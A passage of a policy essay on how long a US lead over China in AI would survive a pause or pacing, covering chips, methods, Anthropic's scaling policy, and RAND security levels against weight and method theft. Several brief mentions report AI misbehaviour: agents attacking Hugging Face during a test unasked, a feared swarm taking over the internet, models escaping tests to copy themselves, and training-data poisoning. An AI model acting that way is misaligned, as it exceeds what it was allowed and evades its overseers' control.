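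The lack of a speedup is weaker evidence than it looks, because the work people still do limits how much automation can speed up research. If people do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. A loop might therefore begin only when AI does almost all the work. The evaluation group METR, using a simple forecasting model, expects AI to do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028, and both companies benefit if investors believe this.

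Full automation might also do no more than keep the present trend going. Fist and colleagues give two reasons: a shortage of compute for experiments and diminishing returns to research effort. They add that developers could run short of data, and that skills learned on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

These bottlenecks affect the balance between countries differently. If experiments limit research, extra AI researchers add little without more chips. In the extreme case, research output depends on compute alone, and the American advantage stays tenfold after automation. This weakens the case for a runaway loop but makes compute more important. If data or messy problems limit research instead, the people who hold the data and can judge the results stay valuable, and many of them work in hospitals and factories. China's wide deployment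 would then be worth more than it is now.

Either way, automating AI research would probably widen the gap between the best models and the ones people can use. Fist and colleagues warn that a leading company could keep increasingly powerful models to itself. Chips running automated AI researchers can't serve customers at the same time. The country's best models could then improve quickly while its businesses and defenders used models that were far behind.

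If AI models could do AI research, a country with chips but few researchers, such as the United Arab Emirates, could run them on its chips to make up for its lack of talent. It would still need a good enough model, and the United States could refuse to supply one, so the country might have to make do with Chinese open-weight models.

### Which gaps last

The gap in chipmaking looks the most durable, since China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before the 2030s. The gap in access to chips is much less secure because it depends on licenses, smuggling and rentals, any of which can change within a year.

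The distribution of talent between countries changes slowly. China took several years to overtake the United States as a place where NeurIPS authors work, and the United States could not reverse the change much faster, since students take years to train.

Individual methods spread from leaders to followers within months, as happened with reasoning models. But the American capability lead has persisted, because the leaders had usually advanced further by the time the followers caught up. That lead lasts only as long as American companies keep advancing.

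Adoption can be fast or slow. The share of working-age people using AI in the United Arab Emirates rose from 59.4 to 70.1 percent between two editions of Microsoft's estimates, and the United States climbed three places in the ranking in one quarter. Changing how an organization works takes much longer, as the weather services found.

Automated research would speed up shifts in talent more than in compute, algorithms or deployment. China built its talent lead over decades by expanding its universities, but that lead could shrink in the time it takes to fill data centers with chips. If the United States licensed three million H200s to China, that would also increase the number of researchers China has, because the chips could run automated ones.

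## Which advantage does a pause use up?

A pause uses up a lead in methods much faster than a lead in chips, because a rival can learn a paused developer's methods but can't use its chips. How much of a lead is lost also depends on what the developer stops doing, and people use "pause" to mean several different things.

### What a developer can stop

In a full stop, a developer ends all training and research on new models and switches off its most capable existing ones. In a halt to training, it stops making new models but keeps running the existing ones for customers. Customers keep paying, which lets the developer buy more chips, and defenders can keep using the models to find software flaws. Rivals can also keep distilling those models, which a full stop would prevent.

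A developer could instead continue at a slower pace, or keep all its chips busy but move some of them from capability research to safety research. Fist and colleagues call this kind of shift "pacing". They want policymakers to work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and to set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to serving customers or to building applications. This would limit a future acceleration, but AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

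Delaying a release does not slow development if the company's researchers keep using the new model. The newsletter essay *America First* makes this point about slower public releases in general. A delay shrinks the lead that customers can use, but the developer's lead over its rivals stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose one country has ten times as much effective compute as its rival. Each year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold and the best methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. By the conversion formula, the leader is 10.2 months ahead, whether its advantage comes from more chips or better methods. But a full pause shrinks a lead in chips and a lead in methods at different rates.

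If the leader has ten times the chips and the same methods, the rival has nothing to copy. It adds chips at fivefold a year and has to discover better methods itself, at threefold a year. It needs a tenfold improvement to draw level, so the stop can last

ln(10) / ln(5 × 3) = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

If the leader has the same number of chips but methods that are ten times as efficient, the rival can copy. Followers have matched existing models with about 16 times less training compute each year, at the median capability level. At that rate the stop can last

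ln(10) / ln(5 × 16) = 0.53 years, or 6.3 months.

Suppose the leader stops for only six months while both countries keep buying chips. Each country's compute grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the ratio of chips does not change. A leader with more chips loses ground only because its rival's methods improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Its advantage falls from 10 to 5.8, which is equivalent to a lead of 7.8 months. If the leader instead has better methods, its rival's methods improve by a factor of √16, or 4. The leader's advantage then falls from 10 to 2.5, which is equivalent to a lead of 4.1 months. The six-month stop therefore uses up 2.4 months of a lead in chips but 6.1 months of a lead in methods.

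These results depend heavily on how fast the rival's methods improve while the leader stands still.

| The leader's advantage | Yearly improvement in the rival's methods | Longest possible stop | Lead left after a six-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the chips | None | 17.2 months | 10.2 months |
| Ten times the chips | 3-fold | 10.2 months | 7.8 months |
| Ten times better methods | 16-fold | 6.3 months | 4.1 months |
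| Ten times better methods | 60-fold | 4.8 months | 1.1 months |

The 60-fold rate is the weighted average from the same analysis of followers, and it nearly eliminates a lead in methods within six months. The top row is an extreme case in which the rival can't improve without a leader to follow. China probably falls between the first two rows. Chinese developers find many methods themselves, but they also distill American models and copy American ideas. *America First* concludes that pacing American AI would probably slow open models in other countries too.

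The example also assumes that the leader keeps buying chips. If it bought none for six months while the rival kept buying, its tenfold lead in chips would be worth only 4.2 months at the end. Chips bought before the pause would still work, but with fivefold growth they quickly become a small share of the total. This is a strong argument for halting training rather than making a full stop, since a company with no revenue would struggle to keep ordering chips.

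Export controls lengthen a possible pause for the same reason. If China could add only the chips that Huawei makes, its stock of compute would grow about 1.4-fold in a year. If its methods also improved threefold a year, a tenfold lead in chips would last about 19 months during a complete pause. Smuggled and rented chips make the real figure lower.

### How much time a pause buys

A stockpile of chips preserves the lead but shortens the delay that a pause causes. After a six-month pause, the leader can use its extra chips to immediately start a training run 2.2 times as large as before. This makes up 3.6 of the six lost months, so the frontier is only 2.4 months behind where it would have been. Safety researchers would still have had six months to study the existing models, but the next model would be a bigger jump than usual. The leader could avoid this by resuming with smaller training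 runs, but it would give up more of its lead.

As long as the rival keeps its speed, slowing down uses up a month of lead for every month the leader falls behind its own schedule, just as a pause does. If the leader's progress fell to half its normal speed, a 10.2-month lead would last 20.4 months. In that time the leader would make 10.2 months' worth of progress, so it would be 10.2 months behind its own schedule and have no lead left.

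In the long run, moving compute to safety research uses up less of a lead than a pause does. If the leader permanently moved half of its training compute, its tenfold advantage would fall to fivefold, a one-time loss of 3.1 months. If it also halved its compute for experiments, its methods would improve more slowly. In a simple model where researchers and experiments contribute equally, research output would fall to 71 percent of its previous level, and the lead would shrink by about another 1.4 months a year. A country with ten times its rival's compute could sustain this for years.

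The American lead seems to come much more from chips than from methods. The compute ratio alone would explain a lead of about ten months, and the measured lead is six to eight. But American developers couldn't pause for all six to eight months and still be ahead. A new training run takes perhaps three months, so they would have to resume after three to five months to have a better model ready by the time China caught up.

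### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most proposed safety rules are far milder than a pause. The best-known American bills would make the largest AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that OpenAI would pay $25 million for the same work, about a thousandth of his lowest estimate for the cost of training GPT-6.

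People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for rules that advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. By the conversion formula, that would shorten the United States' lead by less than three days.

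Even if Alexander's figure is much too low, the loss of lead would be modest. Rules that added 10 percent to training costs would use up about two weeks of lead, and rules that doubled those costs would use up about three months. He compares this with selling advanced chips to China. He cites an Institute for Progress projection for 2026 in which the United States adds ten times as much compute as China if smuggling continues, but only about twice as much if Washington also allows large chip sales. If the ratio of total American to Chinese compute fell from ten to two, the United States would lose about seven months of lead.

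Safety rules can also cause delays. A rule requiring a month of outside testing before each release would cost little but would shorten the lead that customers can use by a month. Fist and colleagues mention a federal program that gives early access to new models for 30 days so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have the same capability. The developer can keep training its next model during those 30 days, so the program doesn't slow frontier development, and defenders gain from the wait.

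Rules for the users of AI affect deployment instead, and a lead in chips does little to offset them. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 law, which would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. The cost would have fallen on thousands of small organizations, many of which might not have used AI at all as a result. Since Alexander expects China to compete mainly in applications, he thinks rules like this threaten the American position more than safety tests do.

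He also argues that safety rules could lengthen the lead. Some require companies to protect their model weights, which makes theft harder, and a chip that reports its location is harder to smuggle. A small burden now might also prevent much harsher rules after an accident. Fist and colleagues share this last concern.

### Whether a lead can pay for caution

Alexander's argument assumes that the United States will keep a large advantage. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, doubts this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

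On the first assumption, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. But percentage gaps between scores are a poor measure of a lead, and the average lead measured by Epoch AI has stayed around seven months.

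Abiri's second point is that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he argues that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. Car makers had decades to adapt to those standards, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI companies that release new models every few months. Like Alexander, he thinks that abandoning safety rules would gain the United States very little. The two differ on what to expect from the lead. If Abiri is right that it can't last, no country can plan a long pause around it.

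A government may also prefer to keep its lead rather than use it to be cautious. Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper on competition with China that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. This suggests that a wide lead makes caution easier, but it doesn't show that leaders with a wide lead will be cautious. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

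Alexander notes that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, opposed safety rules because they might help China, yet also worked to loosen the controls on selling chips to it. By Alexander's figures, the chip sales would reduce the US lead far more than the rules would. Some officials, then, would sooner give up part of the lead for exports than for safety.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks both sides are too vague about what the lead is. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the country must lead in, by how much and for how long. These details matter because, as the worked example shows, two leads of 10.2 months can differ by four months in how long a stop they allow.

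### What Anthropic promises about pausing

Anthropic's safety policy makes pausing depend on a lead. Older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level, and the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause and call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

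The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
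| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic does not say how many months count as significant, and it warns that it will often have to judge with too little information. The first promise also tends to expire, because it depends on a lead that the pause uses up. If a company with a four-month lead thought that two months were too few to be significant, it would stop pausing once its lead had halved.

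Anthropic says it made the change because a lone pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

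Critics saw the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part response by the blogger Zvi, says Anthropic abandoned commitments including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. An advocate of the change at Anthropic replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

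In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The policy now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its commitments don't require it. The company still decides whether to pause, so outsiders can hardly hold it to that sentence.

### From pausing to pacing

Public discussion moved from pausing AI development to pacing it in the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the letter does not define the mechanisms. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which gives up none of the lead now. The letter also claims that AI research is close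 to full automation. Fist and colleagues consider this uncertain but partly supported by evidence, and they recommend preparations that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for pacing AI development because AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

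The plan has three steps, and they use up the lead to very different degrees:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. It costs staff time and some secrecy, but hardly any lead.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. If China does not slow down too, these limits use up the American lead.
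- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. If China slowed down by the same amount, the lead would stay as it is.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. A year's delay by American companies alone would sacrifice it, because the lead is only six to eight months. Kumari reports that Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

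One way around this is to lengthen the lead before pausing. In May, Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about enough to cover Amodei's extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with protection against theft and distillation. In the worked example, chip controls matter most because a lead in chips survives a pause best. The controls would also protect Anthropic's business, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to want them.

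In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that his company, Anthropic, would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He proposes legislation that includes testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over all of AI research. By his own account, Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

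The leaders of rival companies mostly welcomed the September essay. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also expressed support. He adds that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

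Observers disagree about whether the lead is large enough for a slowdown. Alberto argues that pacing need not end the West's dominance, because China is too far behind. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning comes first. Neither conclusion holds for every slowdown. By any of the usual estimates, the United States would still be ahead after two or three months, but not after a year.

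### What stops a domestic competitor?

A single company has much less time for a pause than its country does. American companies have similar chips, so one company's lead over another comes largely from its methods, which spread more quickly between American companies than between countries. According to AI Futures Project, companies hire each other's top researchers and then question them about technical secrets, which is one reason all the large developers are within about a year of one another.

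If an American company has the same chips as its nearest competitor and methods that are twice as efficient, it leads by 3.1 months at the frontier's normal speed. If the company paused and the competitor caught up on methods at the 16-fold rate, the lead would be gone in 1.9 months, and the company that worried most about safety would no longer have the best model. The paused company might also lose customers and researchers to the competitor. If it gave up rented chips to save money, the competitor could rent them.

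Anthropic's first promise may never apply, because it requires that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. As long as they stay close, neither can have clear evidence that the other will not soon catch up.

Amodei relies partly on reputation. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become interested in the practice once a few people have done so. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk assessment. But reputation is a weak reason to give up months of revenue, and Amodei concedes that there is commercial pressure in the opposite direction.

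An agreement between companies would remove the competitor's advantage if each could check that the others were keeping to it. Embedded evaluators could do the checking. OpenAI has said it will let them in, and Anthropic says it has begun working with them. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, presumably because competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Companies could also leave a voluntary agreement whenever it became expensive.

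Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies decide this among themselves. He agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the ranking would stay roughly the same, which would benefit the leader. The proposal may still be good, but its rules should come from someone who doesn't benefit from the current ranking.

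A law that applies to every American developer would deal with both problems. No company could overtake another by refusing to slow down, and the government would set the terms. One criterion Fist and colleagues set is that new rules should not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. They also support federal bills that would require companies to report on the risks of models they use only internally. Without such reports, a regulator couldn't tell whether a company that claimed to have paused was still using an unreleased model to build the next one.

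Amodei accepts that laws can take a long time to pass while AI advances quickly, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Until laws pass, an American company that paused alone could rely only on its competitors' restraint. Its lead might last a couple of months, or less if its best researchers left for a company that was still training new models.

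## What can security protect, and what can it not?

How long a leader can pause without losing its lead also depends on what its rival can steal in the meantime. The rival can copy model weights and methods, but it has to hire researchers away or pressure them, and it can't copy chips.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately without doing any research, but how much work they get from it depends on how many chips they have. Suppose the leader has a million H100-equivalents for inference, its rival has 100,000, and each AI worker needs ten. The leader can then run 100,000 workers, while the rival can run only 10,000 weaker ones because it has fewer chips and an older model. Stealing the leader's model would make the rival's workers as good as the leader's, but the leader would still have ten times as many. If the rival's own models need less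 compute to run, as AISI's price comparison suggests, switching to the stolen model could leave it with fewer workers than before.

That limit protects an economic lead better than it protects a head start in cyber defense. A country needs to run millions of copies of a model to transform its economy, but a few hundred may be enough to search a rival's power grid for software flaws. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

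A stolen model also goes out of date. A rival eight months behind would have built an equally good model in about eight months anyway, and by then the leader would have a better one. To stay level, the rival would have to steal each new model. Meanwhile, it could train its own models on the stolen one's outputs, including the hidden reasoning and exact word probabilities that companies withhold from customers. None of the 2026 measures against distillation would stop this, because they all work on the company's own platform.

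Stolen methods are useful for longer than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights let a thief use one model, whereas methods give them the ability to build later ones. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

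By the conversion formula, a leader with ten times a rival's training compute and methods twice as efficient has 20 times the effective compute, or a lead of roughly 13.3 months. If the rival steals the methods, the advantage falls to tenfold and the lead to 10.2 months, a loss of 3.1 months. The stolen methods also double the effective compute of every chip the rival buys until newer methods replace them.

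A rival might soon learn the same methods without theft. At the 16-fold yearly rate at which followers catch up, a twofold advantage from better methods disappears in three months. Theft matters most for a method that leaves no visible trace in the finished model, because outsiders may take years to find it. It also matters more when the thief has plenty of chips. A poor country could run a few copies of a stolen model but could do little with a stolen training method.

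In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both American methods and the weights of finished models but never quite closes the gap, because it has less compute. This fits the measured lead, most of which the compute ratio can explain. The scenario would be less plausible if a single secret method made one developer's AI researchers far better than everyone else's.

Little of a lead in deployment can be stolen. A spy who copied a bank's AI software would still have to persuade other banks to reorganize their work around it. The exception is knowledge of how to run models with less compute. If a stolen technique halved the compute each worker needs, the rival in the example could run 20,000 workers instead of 10,000.

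### Chips can be destroyed

An enemy can destroy thousands of chips by attacking one building, while a smuggler gets only the chips he takes. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, which caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not strike it.

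The New Carlisle site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Destroying it would barely change the ratio of computing power between the two countries, but it could set back the companies that share it by months. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no American agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centers, because the government has not designated the industry as critical infrastructure.

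A rival could also sabotage a model by poisoning its training data, without entering the developer's facilities. Help Net Security cites research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large its training data is. Securing the weights doesn't prevent poisoning, since developers collect much of that data from the open web.

### RAND's five security levels

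*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the usual security scale. Each of its five levels describes protection against a stronger class of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from weights to methods.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What such an attacker has | Typical measures to protect methods |
|---|---|---|---|
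| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, and research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or a job at the company | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of unusual behavior |
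| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, strict travel rules, exit searches |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

The levels are cumulative, and a company can choose different ones for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. RAND says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, but only that a level 5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most attacks of its own class.

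Model weights are easier to protect than methods because they are large and stay in few places. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to 10 megabits a second, copying the model out would take more than 18 days, and somebody might notice. A method can be a few lines of code. Experts at a workshop RAND held in May 2025 said that the Transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

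Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, six of them new to the framework. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about bribed or blackmailed staff, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much at conferences. Even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These ratings are judgments, not the results of staged attacks, but they agree with the few public cases.

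### Where the laboratories stand

No leading company publishes a rating on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to infer each company's level. Anthropic came closest to stating one in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Since RAND's level 3 includes insiders, Anthropic was aiming between levels 2 and 3.

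In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended that the whole field reach roughly level 4 before any developer had a model that could fully automate AI research. This was a target and does not describe Google DeepMind's own security.

Outside assessments were more critical. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged the security of leading laboratories to be "far from where it needs to be" against prioritized attacks by hostile states. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, a speaker said that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although he expected them to stop. Any company that kept weights on laptops would have failed RAND's level 2, which requires them to be only on servers.

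By 2026 RAND's researchers thought that most frontier developers might already have the level 1 and 2 security measures that protect methods. For weights, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months. The plan dates from August 2026, which suggests that the industry had not reached level 3 by then. The timetable is about as long as the American capability lead, so a company that started now would finish at about the time Chinese developers matched its current models, and the controls would protect its later ones.

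Level 5 takes much longer to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, begins with requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later.

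A company could reach level 5 sooner if it protected only finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that could be built today with proven technology. It splits the system into separate zones and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. This design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit researchers, because researchers change their software every day.

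### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In 2022 and 2023, while he was involved with technology companies in China, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China.

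Ding's material described the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, so it was only partly useful to anyone without chip factories. The software that makes thousands of chips work together would be easier to use than the chip details. His method was simple enough for a determined amateur with a job at Google. Level 3 is supposed to stop this kind of theft by controlling the copying of text and monitoring for unusual behavior.

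In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, because no customer data was involved and it believed the hacker was a private individual. The incident became public more than a year later. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. As in Ding's case, the accused was an insider, but the alleged beneficiary was another American company.

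Model weights have mostly leaked through people who were allowed to have them. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of the French company's older models. Neither model was the best at the time.

These cases are a poor guide to what intelligence agencies can do. An agency would try not to be noticed, and a company may keep quiet even about a clumsy hacker, as OpenAI did. The cases do show that cheap measures would have prevented some losses, and that attackers have not always needed sophisticated methods.

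### What security costs the other parts of a lead

Researchers would most dislike the measures that best protect methods. Level 4 includes rules on international travel, reports on personal relationships, reviews of publications and social media, and remote work only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on secret methods, and a company may need living quarters on site. AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if their employer put them on a secure military base and banned phones.

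The United States could lose even more researchers to vetting than to secrecy, because most of the leading researchers who work there earned their first degree abroad. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a rule that only cleared staff may see the best methods could exclude many of the people who invent them.

The simple model of research used earlier gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. A developer that lost half its researchers because of strict security rules would lose about 1.4 months of lead a year. Keeping a twofold advantage in methods secret would save 3.1 months, but only once, so after a little over two years the rules would have lost more time than they saved. Half is a pessimistic guess, and a company could apply the strictest rules to a small group. If AI systems took over most of the research, losing people would reduce the lead less and the secrets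 would be worth more, so the case for strict security would be stronger.

Compartments also slow the researchers who stay, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which would slightly raise the risk of leaks because each evaluator is one more person to bribe or trick.

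Wide deployment also makes secrecy harder. Any customer can distill the model, and rivals learn from a public release that a new capability is possible. A company that serves customers around the world must also copy its weights to data centers in many places. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the question of whether enough data centers can be built in the United States. Sites are available quickly in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but IAPS considers data centers outside the West especially vulnerable to attack. A country may therefore have to choose between more compute and better security.

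Technology can reduce some of these conflicts. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, in which the model runs inside a sealed part of the processor that blocks debugging tools and proves cryptographically that it is running the approved code. The operator of a foreign data center could then serve the model without seeing its weights. The design protects the weights only while the model is in use, so a thief could still steal them from an unprotected backup.

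Strict access rules can also push users elsewhere. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people choose between monitored and unmonitored access to AI, and examines when raising the cost of access makes proliferation worse. A hospital that could use an American model only through a costly, isolated facility might download a Chinese open-weight model instead. The rules would reduce the problem of stolen weights, but they would also shrink the American lead in use abroad.

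A Chinese developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft, but Beijing's travel curbs could drive researchers away, as strict vetting could in America.

### Whether security can hold against a state

Strong security is worth having even if it isn't perfect. RAND estimates that the strongest cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that level 5 is meant to stop. A company at level 3 can therefore lose its weights to a routine operation. If the company reaches level 4, a state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal them and give up another target.

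The defense against China also doesn't have to last long. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it. Security can't stop a rival from building its own version. Protecting a model's weights therefore preserves at most the capability lead, currently six to eight months, and security that holds for eight months has done nearly all it can. It has to keep out criminals and small states for longer, because they can't train such models themselves.

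Skeptics doubt that a company can manage even eight months. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which no company can prevent alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could carry hidden surveillance or sabotage devices into American data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. The cost of an attack would not deter a state either. The $1 billion that RAND assigns to a top-priority operation is about 1 percent of what four Chinese technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

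The time such an operation takes might deter spies more. If it takes years, they can't wait for a particular model to appear before starting. They have to gain access beforehand, through a planted employee or a compromised device, and keep it. Level 4 is designed to make this difficult. Companies replace hardware often, require staff to take holidays so that colleagues can notice irregularities, and encrypt each compartment separately so that one spy learns only part of the whole.

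The skeptics' argument is stronger for methods than for weights. Thousands of employees need some of the know-how to do their jobs, they change employers, and the products they build reveal part of it. Experts at the RAND workshop didn't dispute that strong protection would be expensive, and most didn't dispute the threat. They disagreed about whether a company's secrets were worth the expense. Most methods probably aren't, because rivals find them within months. Levels 1 to 3 would still be worth having for almost any developer, because they stop criminals and people like Ding at a cost that a company can bear.

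Model weights justify more security, especially if the model can do AI research. A rival that stole such a model could use copies of it as researchers as well as workers, though only as many as its chips could run. Laboratories also need security because they have trouble controlling their own models, and a system that can break out of a test could help to copy itself or its developer's secrets.

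A company that pays for this level of security alone takes on costs its competitors avoid. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort, and Fist and colleagues want the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Either would take time, and there may not be much. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a building that could protect it against a leading state would already have to be in design.

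## Which advantage gives a country leverage in negotiations?

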